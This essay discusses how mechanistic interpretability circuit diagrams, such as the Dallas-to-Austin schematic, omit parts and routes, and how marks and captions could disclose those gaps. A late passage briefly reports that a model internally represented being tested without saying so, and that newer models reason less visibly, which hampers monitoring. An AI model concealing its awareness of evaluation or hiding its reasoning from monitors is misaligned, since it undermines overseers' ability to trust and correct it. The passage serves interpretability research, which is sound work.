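In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some result. The entities are parts, such as a channel in a nerve cell's membrane, and the activities are what the parts do, such as opening or binding. Scientists seldom describe all of these, and often give a mechanism schema, a shortened description that they could fill in with parts and activities they already know. One example is James Watson's 1965 diagram of how cells use genes, with arrows from DNA to RNA and from RNA to protein. The word "transcription" on the first arrow stands for many steps that a biologist could list.

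A mechanism sketch, by contrast, has gaps that nobody can fill yet. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells build proteins. It included the source of energy and the site of assembly, but no step that put the building blocks in the right order. Machamer and colleagues call it an incomplete sketch. In a 1999 letter, Zamecnik recalled that his group had known DNA must have some role. Nobody could have learned this from the drawing, because a step the author left out looks the same as one the author never thought of.

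A circuit diagram usually omits some details that readers could look up, as a schema does, and others that nobody understands, as a sketch does. In the Dallas diagram, the "Texas" box is schema-like because readers can find the features inside it in the published graph. The missing arrow for the shortcut is also schema-like, since Lindsey and colleagues knew about the shortcut and described it in the text. But the method takes attention as given, so nobody can fill in why the model carried information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. The error nodes are also gaps of this second kind. The drawing has the same clean lines throughout, so readers can't tell the two kinds of omission apart.

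Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, is more worried about gaps that words conceal. A black box or a question mark at least shows readers that something is missing. Filler terms such as "activate", "encode" and "represent" can stand for a process that nobody has identified, and people who forget this have "only an illusion of understanding". Circuit research uses all three words, and some have a definite meaning there. For example, "activate" refers to an edge with a calculated weight. A label such as "say a capital" is closer to filler, because it describes what a group of features does to the output without explaining how the model distinguishes capitals from other cities.

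Craver also points out that anything can be drawn as boxes and arrows, so a box in a diagram may not be a real part. He lists several signs that a part is real: it has a stable set of properties, independent methods detect it, scientists can use it to change other things, it exists under ordinary conditions, and it matters to the result. Ion channels clearly show these signs, since biologists have purified them, recorded from them one at a time and blocked them with drugs. The "Texas" box does well on two of the signs, because swapping its features for California ones changes the model's answer. It does worse on stability, since its membership depends on the prompt, and on independent detection, since the evidence for it comes mainly from features in a replacement model.

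A short description may also have a very narrow scope. Machamer and colleagues compare Watson's diagram with the one for retroviruses, which runs from RNA to DNA, back to RNA and then to protein. The two are equally abstract, but Watson's holds for most species, while the retrovirus diagram holds only for an unusual group of viruses. The Dallas diagram is also narrow in scope. It describes one prompt, although its labels look general because they are a few ordinary words.

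### Why less detail can explain more

Craver accepts that a complete description of a mechanism would be useless for most purposes and "utterly unilluminating to human beings". That is a practical defence of simple diagrams, based on the limits of human memory. Levy and Bechtel (2013) offer a stronger defence in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*. They argue that the pattern of causal connections in a mechanism can sometimes explain its behaviour, and that scientists find such explanations by leaving out the details of the parts and using tools such as graph theory.

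They think that supporters of mechanistic explanation have tended to emphasise specific parts and operations instead. Stinson replies in *Back to the cradle* that Machamer and colleagues do leave room for abstraction, and that abstract schemas are important in how scientists discover mechanisms. The two sides therefore disagree about emphasis, and neither objects to a diagram merely because it is simple.

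GPT-2 small illustrates Levy and Bechtel's point. The model still scores the right name above the wrong one after researchers disable all its name mover heads, because other heads take over. This explanation doesn't depend on how each head computes its output, and the same pattern explains why a hospital's lights stay on when the mains supply fails and a generator starts. Detail about individual heads would make the pattern harder to see.

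This argument justifies leaving out the contents of the boxes, but it makes leaving out connections harder to justify. If the pattern of connections is the explanation, a diagram that omits a route shows a different pattern. A reader who wants to know whether the model reasons in two steps needs to see the shortcut, but doesn't need the list of features in the "Texas" box.

### A condition that a summary must meet

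Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple description is true to a complicated system. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, base their version on a definition that Beckers and Halpern published in 2019. It needs a rule, τ, that turns any state of the detailed model into a state of the diagram, for example by adding up the features in a box. It also needs a rule, ω, that matches changes in the model to changes in the diagram. A researcher can then get a prediction in two ways:

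1. Change the model, let it run, and summarise the result.
2. Summarise the model first, make the matching change in the diagram, and follow the arrows.

The two must agree for every change that the diagram is supposed to cover:

τ(model after change i) = diagram after change ω(i)

A box can look reasonable and still fail. Suppose a box contains two features with activities a and b, its value is a + b, and its effect on the next box is 0.9a + 0.1b. If the two features matter equally often, the best single strength for the arrow is 0.5.

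| a | b | Box value | Actual effect | Effect predicted by the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three settings give the box the same value, so in the diagram they are one and the same change. In the model they have three different effects. No choice of strength can fix this, because an arrow of 0.9 would be right for the first row and badly wrong for the second. Rewriting the effect shows what the box has lost:

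0.9a + 0.1b = 0.5(a + b) + 0.4(a − b)

The first term depends only on the box's value, but the second depends on how the activity is divided between the two features, which the diagram doesn't record.

The box is still a safe summary in several situations:

- The two features have equal effects. If the effect were 0.5a + 0.5b, the second term would vanish.
- The two features always move together. If b always equals a, the effect is always half the box's value. If b is always a third of a, the strength is 0.7, and the arrow is again exact.
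- The diagram claims only a direction. Both weights are positive, so more of either feature always means a larger effect, and an unlabelled arrow meaning "promotes" is correct. If b had a weight of −0.1, even that would fail.
- Readers can tolerate the error. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the first two rows would have effects of 0.55 and 0.45 against a prediction of 0.5.

Another remedy is to define the box's value as 0.9a + 0.1b, which matches the effect exactly. This works if the box has only one outgoing arrow. If the box also feeds a second target with an effect of 0.1a + 0.9b, one value can't match both effects, and the features need separate boxes.

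The usual way of testing a box can miss this fault. Researchers normally multiply the activity of every feature in a group by the same factor, which keeps the features in the same proportions. Suppose that a is 0.6 and b is 0.2 on some prompt. The box's value is 0.8 and the effect is 0.56, a strength of 0.7. Reversing both features gives −0.8 and −0.56, which is the same strength. Every other multiplier also gives 0.7, so the arrow passes each time. On another prompt, where a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the box's value is still 0.8 but the effect is only 0.24.

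A better test changes the proportions but keeps the total the same. On the first prompt, a researcher could raise a by 0.1 and lower b by 0.1. According to the diagram, the effect should stay the same because the box's value is still 0.8, but the actual effect rises by 0.08. This test is worth running on real boxes because Arora and colleagues found that neurons with similar inputs and opposite effects are common.

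### When the summary does the work

The condition is hard to meet only if there are limits on τ, the rule for summarising a network. Sutter and colleagues prove that if τ can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

A complicated rule can meet the formal condition without making the two-feature box informative. Instead of adding a and b, someone could interleave their decimal digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. Every combination of a and b then has its own box value, so the value always determines the effect. But nobody can interpret the number, and the arrow hides a calculation that first has to separate the digits. Similarly, if every input leaves a different trace in a network's activity, a powerful enough rule can recover the input from the trace and carry out the algorithm itself.

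Sutter and colleagues tried this on the indirect object task. They measured success with interchange interventions. In each one, researchers take the internal state that stands for a box on one input, insert it while the network processes another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With flexible rules, the predictions were correct in 100% of tests on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and so couldn't find the right name in a sentence. The rules also worked on the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either.

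Limiting τ to linear rules, which only add and rescale activities, removes this problem. But there is good evidence that networks encode some information in non-linear ways, which a linear rule would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. But they also found that simpler rules were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so a match that needs only a simple rule is probably some evidence of what a model has learned.

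This result doesn't undermine most circuit schematics, because each box is a plain sum of named features. But researchers still choose which features to include and how to group them. A perfect record would be weaker evidence if they could keep regrouping features until every intervention matched the diagram. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups before running the interventions.

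### The compression objection

Some critics think that no diagram of a large model could be both short and right. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare the weights of an advanced model, which take up terabytes, with the explanation researchers want, which a person must be able to hold in mind. They put that explanation at about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is less than a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a vastly smaller model could presumably do the same job, and nobody would have needed the large one. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

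They accept that researchers can compress models a good deal by picking out core features, but they worry that this leaves out the many rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's size is used to handle those cases, and the risks are often found there.

This is a convincing argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but the Dallas diagram doesn't attempt that. The diagram is better understood as explaining a contrast, such as why the model outputs "Austin" for a prompt about Dallas and "Sacramento" for one about Oakland. Researchers can explain a contrast by describing only what differs between the two cases. Suppose that the score for "Austin" is the sum of 1,000 contributions and that 980 of them are the same on both prompts. The other 20 account for the entire difference in the score. In real models, the shared parts can affect how much the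 others matter, but researchers can often treat the shared parts as fixed.

A short explanation of this kind also refers to parts of the model without reproducing them. The diagram doesn't need a list of state capitals, because its "Texas" and "say a capital" boxes refer to features that already serve that purpose. Nobody could rebuild the model from the diagram, so the diagram's brevity doesn't imply that the model is needlessly large. A single answer also involves only a small part of the replacement model, since nearly all of its features are inactive on any one prompt.

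Craver's account of relevance supports this reply. He holds that the question determines which information is relevant, but that relevance is a matter of fact once the question is fixed. So researchers who state the contrast they want to explain can test whether the omitted features make a difference to it, and need not rely on taste to decide which boxes are too "boring" to draw.

### What remains of the objection

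The reply works for individual diagrams but not for the larger aim of showing that a model is safe. Even one question about the capitals of fifty states gives 1,225 pairs to compare. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a collection of contrasts, however good each one is, can't assure anyone that a model will never behave dangerously, because the dangerous case may be one that nobody thought to compare.

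An explanation may also fail on cases slightly different from those researchers tested. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task. A slight change to the task's format made those parts perform worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

Some contrasts may have no short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who picks one parking space over the next. The reason may be obvious, such as a shady tree, but often the choice results from many small influences. If a model's preference for one word over another comes from thousands of weak contributions, any diagram with six boxes will be wrong or seriously incomplete. This may be true of some of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain, while better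 tools might explain others, but nobody knows how many fall into each group.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt the assumption that models reason through processes people can grasp. There is now some evidence against that doubt. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents his overall view as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could draw diagrams of a model's own neurons and avoid the errors of a replacement model. They would still have to choose a few neurons out of a great many, so understandable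 neurons alone don't make a short explanation possible.

### The retreat from complete explanation

The Anthropic team that drew the Dallas diagram no longer mainly aims to explain models completely. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, the study's lead author, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. He wrote that over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

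This is partly a concession to the compression objection, since Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account has proven difficult, but he also cites urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from their text, and several have misbehaved in ways that need investigation. Those investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation led it to act as it did. The second is a question about a contrast, which a small diagram may be able to answer.

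The change matters most to readers of existing schematics when a diagram is a sketch. Craver regards a gap as harmless when it is a placeholder for future work. If the researchers best placed to fill the gaps in these diagrams have turned to other problems, many may stay open, and it would be a mistake to read the diagrams as early parts of a complete account.

Some newer methods don't describe a mechanism. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 with this method before its release, they found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The descriptions have no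 arrows, so they leave out how the model arrived at a state and what the state then caused. They can also be wrong about the state itself, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

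## Marking omissions in the figure and its caption

A schematic is less likely to mislead readers if they can see what it leaves out. Authors can add marks to the drawing, say more in the caption, or do both. People who look only at the drawing will still see the marks, but each mark adds clutter, and a cluttered schematic loses its main advantage over the full graph. A caption has room for more detail, but readers are more likely to skip it.

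### Six possible marks

| Mark | What readers learn from it | Cost in clutter |
|---|---|---|
| A box for everything not drawn | How much influence takes other routes | One box and at least one arrow |
| A visible error node | How much influence nobody can interpret | One box, and an arrow to each box it feeds |
| Arrow width | Which effects are strong | No new elements, but a scale |
| Separate line styles | Which arrows researchers tested in the original model | No new elements, but a legend |
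| A feature count on each box | How many features share the label | One number per box |
| A symbol for frozen attention | Where the graph can't explain why information moved | A small symbol on some arrows |

The box for undrawn influence needs a number, because nearly every schematic would have such a box. Subtracting the replacement score for the drawn features from the score for the whole graph gives the share of influence that passes through undrawn features. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's scores are 0.30 for the hand-picked features and 0.53 for the automated grouping. If both scores describe the same graph, undrawn features carry at least 0.23 of the influence in the hand-made diagram, and errors account for at most 0.47.

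A single box for everything left out of the diagram can also hide something important. If the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" were inside it, readers would know that the diagram was incomplete but not that the missing part affected the main conclusion. Any known alternative route should therefore have its own arrow, and the box should hold only the rest.

Error nodes take more space to draw. The Dallas diagram has six boxes and an output, so connecting an error node and a "not drawn" box to all of them could add 14 arrows. Instead, part of each box could be shaded in proportion to the share of its input that comes from errors. Another option is a single bar beside the diagram, divided into drawn, undrawn and error shares. The bar takes up little space but doesn't show where the errors enter.

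Arrow width can mislead if it represents only the source's share of the target's input. An arrow that supplies half the input to an unimportant box would then look as wide as one that supplies half the input to the model's output. Multiplying each share by the target's influence on the output, as the pruning algorithm does when it ranks edges, avoids this. The total width entering a box then equals the total width leaving it. Width still doesn't show whether the source promotes or suppresses the target, so suppression needs its own symbol, such as the flat bar that biologists often use in place of an arrowhead.

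A line style for "tested" needs a strict definition. Constrained patching almost guarantees that a direct arrow will pass, so if any intervention counted as a test, authors could make nearly every arrow solid. They should reserve the style for arrows whose tests could have failed, such as those whose effects appear beyond the intervention layer. For the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues already provide more information than a line style can by redrawing the schematic for each intervention. They show how much each box's activity changed and outline in orange the boxes where they expected an effect. This lets readers compare prediction with result, but it requires a separate copy of the diagram for each test.

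The easiest mark to add is the number of features in each box. In the acronym diagram, the labels could read "say D_ (6)" and "say _A (1)". Readers can find this number by hovering over a box in the online version, but not on paper or on a slide. The count doesn't measure importance, since one strong feature can matter more than six weak ones.

The attention symbol would appear on most arrows that connect different words, so readers could easily ignore it. One sentence in the caption may be enough when attention only carries information forward. The symbol is most useful when attention performs the key step, as in the multiple-choice question about World War II. There, an empty box with a question mark could stand for how the model distinguishes 1945 from the other years.

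### How biologists mark gaps

Biologists already put question marks in figures of mechanisms such as the biological clock, to show where they suspect a part or a connection but have not established it. William Bechtel and colleagues, who study the role of diagrams in biology, have drawn attention to this practice. A question mark takes almost no space and gives other researchers something to investigate.

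Systems Biology Graphical Notation, a set of standard symbols for diagrams of processes in cells, distinguishes omitted steps from uncertain ones. A small square stands for a process. Two slanted strokes inside the square mean "omitted process", one or more steps that are known to exist but that the author left out for clarity. A question mark inside the square means "uncertain process", which may not exist.

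Circuit diagrams could use both symbols. The two paths that Ameisen and colleagues left out of their multiple-choice diagram would count as omitted processes, and a direct arrow that might combine several of the model's steps would count as uncertain. Error nodes would need a third symbol, because they certainly contribute to the output but nobody can say what they represent.

A shared standard matters because readers have to learn what the symbols mean. If every research group invented its own symbols, circuit diagrams would have the same problem as the biology textbooks in which an arrow's style had little to do with its meaning.

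### Whether readers understand the marks

The evidence on such marks comes from other kinds of diagram, and it suggests that people seldom guess what an unusual line means.

Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Sketchy Lines for the Visualization of Qualitative Uncertainty*, tested wobbly lines that look hand-drawn. Each participant saw one of six diagrams, such as a social network or a family tree, in which some lines were sketchy, and gave two interpretations of those lines. The researchers analysed answers from 180 people, and only 11.7% of the interpretations concerned uncertainty. The most common interpretation, at 36.7%, was that a sketchy line stood for a different relationship from a straight one. In another 23.3%, it stood for the same relationship with some special quality, often a bad one.

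A second group of 168 people chose from a list of five meanings. Of these, 22.0% chose uncertainty, when random choices would have given about 20%. The share was 28.6% for abstract diagrams and 8.9% for maps, where a wobbly line could be the shape of a railway or a pipe. A third group saw blurred lines instead, and 22.6% chose uncertainty. Boukhelifa and colleagues conclude that sketchiness is as intuitive as blur, which fits these results, but neither was intuitive enough to use without a legend.

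People liked dashed lines best, but the experiments on meaning covered only sketchy and blurred lines, so they provide no evidence that readers would take a dashed arrow to mean an untested connection. Readers could just as easily think the connection was weak or indirect.

The same researchers asked another 160 people to judge how strongly a line had been altered, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The average error was 12.3 percentage points for shades of grey, 12.7 for blur, 13.2 for dashes and 16.6 for sketchiness. *Sketchy Rendering for Information Visualization* (Wood, Isenberg and colleagues, 2012) found larger errors when 80 people compared the sketchiness of two shapes. The typical error was about 30 percentage points, and some people's answers had no relationship to the true values. Wood and colleagues recommend using sketchiness only to rank things. A legend can therefore realistically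 use two styles, for tested and untested, but not a fine scale of confidence.

Marks can also interfere with each other. In the same study, sketchy outlines made people worse at comparing the sizes of shapes. As the outlines became rougher, the errors grew for circles but stayed about the same for rectangles. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) warns that sketchiness, dashes and blur can all obscure the exact position of an edge. An author who uses arrow width to show strength should therefore not make the same arrows sketchy.

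Transparency may work better. *Perception of Line Attributes for Visualization* (2023) cites an experiment on network diagrams in which fuzziness, grain and transparency were robust ways to show a second property of a line, such as uncertainty. This is consistent with the warning about blur, because the exact position of a line matters in a chart but usually not in a network. However, some circuit software already uses faint lines for weak connections, so a reader could mistake an untested arrow for a weak one.

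Authors could also draw the whole schematic in a sketchy style to suggest that it is provisional. Earlier research on architectural drawings found that people were more willing to discuss sketchy images and suggest changes to them. Wood and colleagues tested for a similar effect in charts by asking 52 people to annotate ordinary or sketchy versions. The median number of annotations was 7 for the sketchy charts and 6 for the ordinary ones, not a significant difference. They still suggest that an obviously sketchy style may increase engagement, but this is weak evidence that it would make readers more critical of a circuit diagram.

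### Why authors leave doubt out

Jessica Hullman, a data visualisation researcher, surveyed 90 people who regularly make visualisations for others and interviewed 13 influential designers for *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2020). She found that authors recognised the value of showing uncertainty but usually left it out. They worried about confusing readers or making the data look questionable, and some did not know how to calculate uncertainty.

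Researchers who publish circuit diagrams have similar reasons to leave out the replacement score. A score of 0.30 beside a tidy chain could make a sound finding look like a failure, particularly if other papers don't report one. Individual researchers therefore have little incentive to report it first, which is an argument for journals or research groups to agree on what everyone must report. Leaving the score out doesn't improve the diagram, though. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* points out that omitting uncertainty from forecasts only obscures its effects.

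### What the caption should state

Captions can hold information that has no natural place in a drawing. A useful caption for a schematic would give:

- **Selection:** how many prompts the researchers traced, how many gave a usable graph, and why they chose this one.
- **Size:** the number of nodes in the original graph, in the pruned graph and in the drawing.
- **Scores:** completeness and replacement scores for the drawn part, with everything else counted as error, and the same scores for the whole graph.
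- **Tests:** which arrows the researchers tested, how strongly and at which layers they changed the features, what they measured, and what happened with control features.
- **Other routes:** any known path that could change the interpretation.
- **Source:** a link to the full graph and the list of features in each box.

Different measures can support different conclusions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives the example of an imagined medical model that labels patients as urgent or non-urgent. In the example, a study reports that certain components raise the probability of "urgent", but an auditor finds that some of them hardly affect the model's preference for "urgent" over "non-urgent".

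An answer can become more probable without any change in the model's preference between it and a second answer, if other answers lose probability. Suppose "urgent" and "non-urgent" each have a probability of 20% and all other words share 60%. If an intervention halves the weight of the other words and leaves these two unchanged, the total weight falls from 100 to 70, so "urgent" and "non-urgent" each rise to 20/70, or about 29%. The model's preference between the two has not changed. A caption that reads only "the intervention raised the probability of the answer" would not rule this out.

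Some of the researchers whom Marshall and colleagues interviewed look at a diagram before they read the text, so the caption should state the limit on the main claim first. For the Dallas diagram, one sentence could state that limit: "A direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributes." Other details can follow, and the longest, such as lists of features, can go in an appendix.

### Why a link may not be enough

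Many published schematics already link to a more detailed graph. The link helps readers check the work, but it can't replace a statement of what the schematic omits. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs "require considerable time and effort to understand", even with an interface designed for tracing paths through them. A reader who doesn't already suspect a shortcut has little reason to spend that time looking for one.

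A link to the fuller graph can also be lost when someone copies the figure into a talk or a news article. The linked graph may itself leave parts out, as it does for the Claude 3.5 Haiku diagrams, so a reader who follows the link still can't recover everything that was omitted.

Linking to several versions of a graph can be more helpful than linking to one. Ameisen and colleagues link to all four versions of their acronym graph, each pruned at a different threshold, so readers can compare them and see what pruning removes. Adding the schematic as a fifth version, with its own score, would connect the drawing to the evidence behind it.

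### Showing agreement between runs

A caption can also report whether the circuit reappears when researchers repeat the analysis. CircuitKIT, the toolkit described by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, has a display for checking this. It shows circuits from different random starts, methods or tasks side by side, with heatmaps of how stable the parts are and tables of how closely their importance scores agree.

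How much the circuits differ depends greatly on what the researchers varied. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues ran one method on three random samples of data. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 80% of their combined parts. But when they compared methods, one circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness, although none of its 15 most important parts were among the attention heads in the published circuit. Twelve of the 15 were MLPs. Three related methods recovered 60% to 67% of the published heads.

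The caption "stable across runs" could therefore be true even if another method gives a very different diagram. The caption should state whether the researchers changed the data, the pruning settings, the method or the replacement model. Retraining the replacement model matters especially for attribution graphs because even the units available for the boxes may change. Lan and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts can produce different features.

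A figure could show the fraction of runs in which each arrow appeared, much as Parekh does for pruning settings. If the arrows already vary in width and line style, a separate comparison figure would probably be easier to read.

### Proposals for disclosure in 2026

Two papers from 2026 propose more general reporting rules. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that any paper making a causal claim about a model should state its identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support the proposed cause rather than some other explanation. For example, researchers who disable a component may assume that no dormant route becomes active in its place. The backup heads in GPT-2 small violate that assumption.

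To see whether researchers already do this, Lin and Liu chose ten well-known papers from four areas of interpretability, and one person coded each paper:

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A validation score used as causal support without separate assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

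In the first row, a paper counted as "yes" only if it had a dedicated section. The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods. According to the audit, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, an important forerunner of attribution graphs, discussed some assumptions but did not test them, and it used validation scores as causal support.

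The audit illustrates the problem, but Lin and Liu acknowledge that it can't show how common the problem is in the field, because they selected the papers deliberately. Some of their coding also looks too strict, since a paper can evidently do what they ask without giving it a named section. They record no test of assumptions for the original indirect object study. Yet Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete, which is the first assumption Lin and Liu list for such studies, and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test.

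They then extended the audit to 30 papers, using two coders. The coders again found no dedicated section, but they read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract can't contain such a section, so this result adds almost nothing. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as using a score in place of assumptions. The number of papers that did this was 19 or 26 of the 30, depending on how the researchers settled the disagreements.

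The proposed remedy doesn't depend on the exact counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

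For a schematic, most of this belongs in the text, but the caption could include the most important assumption. In the Dallas case, it could read: "We assume that the features in the replacement model correspond to steps in the original. If they do not, the Texas box may combine several steps or show only part of one." This is more informative than a general warning that the figure is simplified, because readers can see which conclusion may be wrong. Lin and Liu recognise that authors could respond with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for assumptions specific enough to be wrong.

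Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing papers after publication, adding replications, negative results and criticisms. They offer a checklist for claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts, as a small example of what the platform might produce. A language model reads a written explanation and marks whether it gives evidence for each of ten points, including that the circuit is sufficient, that its parts are necessary, and that the result beats a meaningless baseline.

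The checklist is demonstrated on one invented explanation of the indirect object circuit. The explanation passes eight points and fails two, because it doesn't report results from several random starts or explore ties during pruning. A tie occurs when removing either of two parts would have the same effect on the score. Once the algorithm removes one, the other may become essential, so an arbitrary choice can determine which part appears in the diagram.

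The checklist could catch omissions before publication, but it covers only what the authors wrote, so an explanation that falsely mentioned control experiments would pass as easily as a truthful one. One demonstration also can't show how often the language model judges correctly. Lan and colleagues warn against treating such guidelines as proof of quality, since a passed checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The two points that failed are still worth adding to captions, because a reader can't infer either from a finished diagram.

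### One graph drawn twice

The five-node graph used earlier to explain pruning shows how much difference marks and captions can make. A tidy version would leave out the second feature and the error node:

```
[prompt] ---> [F1] ---> [output]
```

> **How the model produces its answer.** The prompt activates F1, which promotes the output. Interventions confirm this pathway.

Every arrow in this drawing is in the graph, but the caption claims much more than the evidence supports. "How the model produces its answer" implies there is only one route, and "confirm this pathway" implies researchers tested both arrows.

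The second version keeps the same chain and marks what the first one omits. The numbers are percentages of all the influence on the output, calculated with the rule for arrow width above. In a finished figure, arrow widths could replace most of these numbers. The example assumes that F1 and the undrawn feature are at the last word of the prompt, so attention must carry information from earlier words to them.

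```
                        [error]  . . . . . . . . . .
                           : 30                    : 10
                           v                       v
[prompt] ---30a---> [F1: 1 feature] ====60====> [output]
   |                                               ^
   +---30a---> [not drawn: 1 feature] -----30------+

====  tested in the original model     ----  not tested
. .   from error nodes                 a     attention frozen
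```

The details of the prompts and the intervention in this caption are invented, but the scores are those of the example:

> **This diagram shows one of at least two routes to the output for a single prompt.** Of the total influence on the output, 30% runs from the prompt through F1, another 30% runs through a feature that we did not draw, and 40% comes from errors that we cannot interpret. We traced 12 similar prompts, obtained readable graphs for 3 and chose the clearest. The main chain contains three of the full graph's five nodes. It has a replacement score of 0.30 and a completeness score of 0.56, compared with 0.60 and 0.79 for the full graph. We tested only the arrow from F1 to the output. Switching F1 off at layers 8 to 10 of the original model, with later layers free to respond, lowered the output's probability from 80% to 50%. Switching off 20 other features of similar activity,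 one at a time, lowered it by at most 3 percentage points. We held attention fixed, so the graph does not explain why information moved between words. We trained one replacement model and have not checked whether another would give the same features. The full graph and feature examples are online.

The number 60 on the arrow from F1 could still confuse a reader who saw only that part of the drawing. Half of the 60 comes from the prompt and half from errors that enter at F1, so the full chain from prompt to output explains only 30% of the output. The error arrow into F1 shows this split, which a single error box attached to the output would not show.

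The marked drawing has five boxes and six arrows, and the tidy one has three boxes and two arrows. That is a large increase for a small graph, and here the marked drawing leaves nothing out. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the same two extra boxes could stand for nearly all of them. If the marked drawing is too much for a slide, the most important addition is the second route, because it carries as much influence from the prompt as the route in the tidy drawing.
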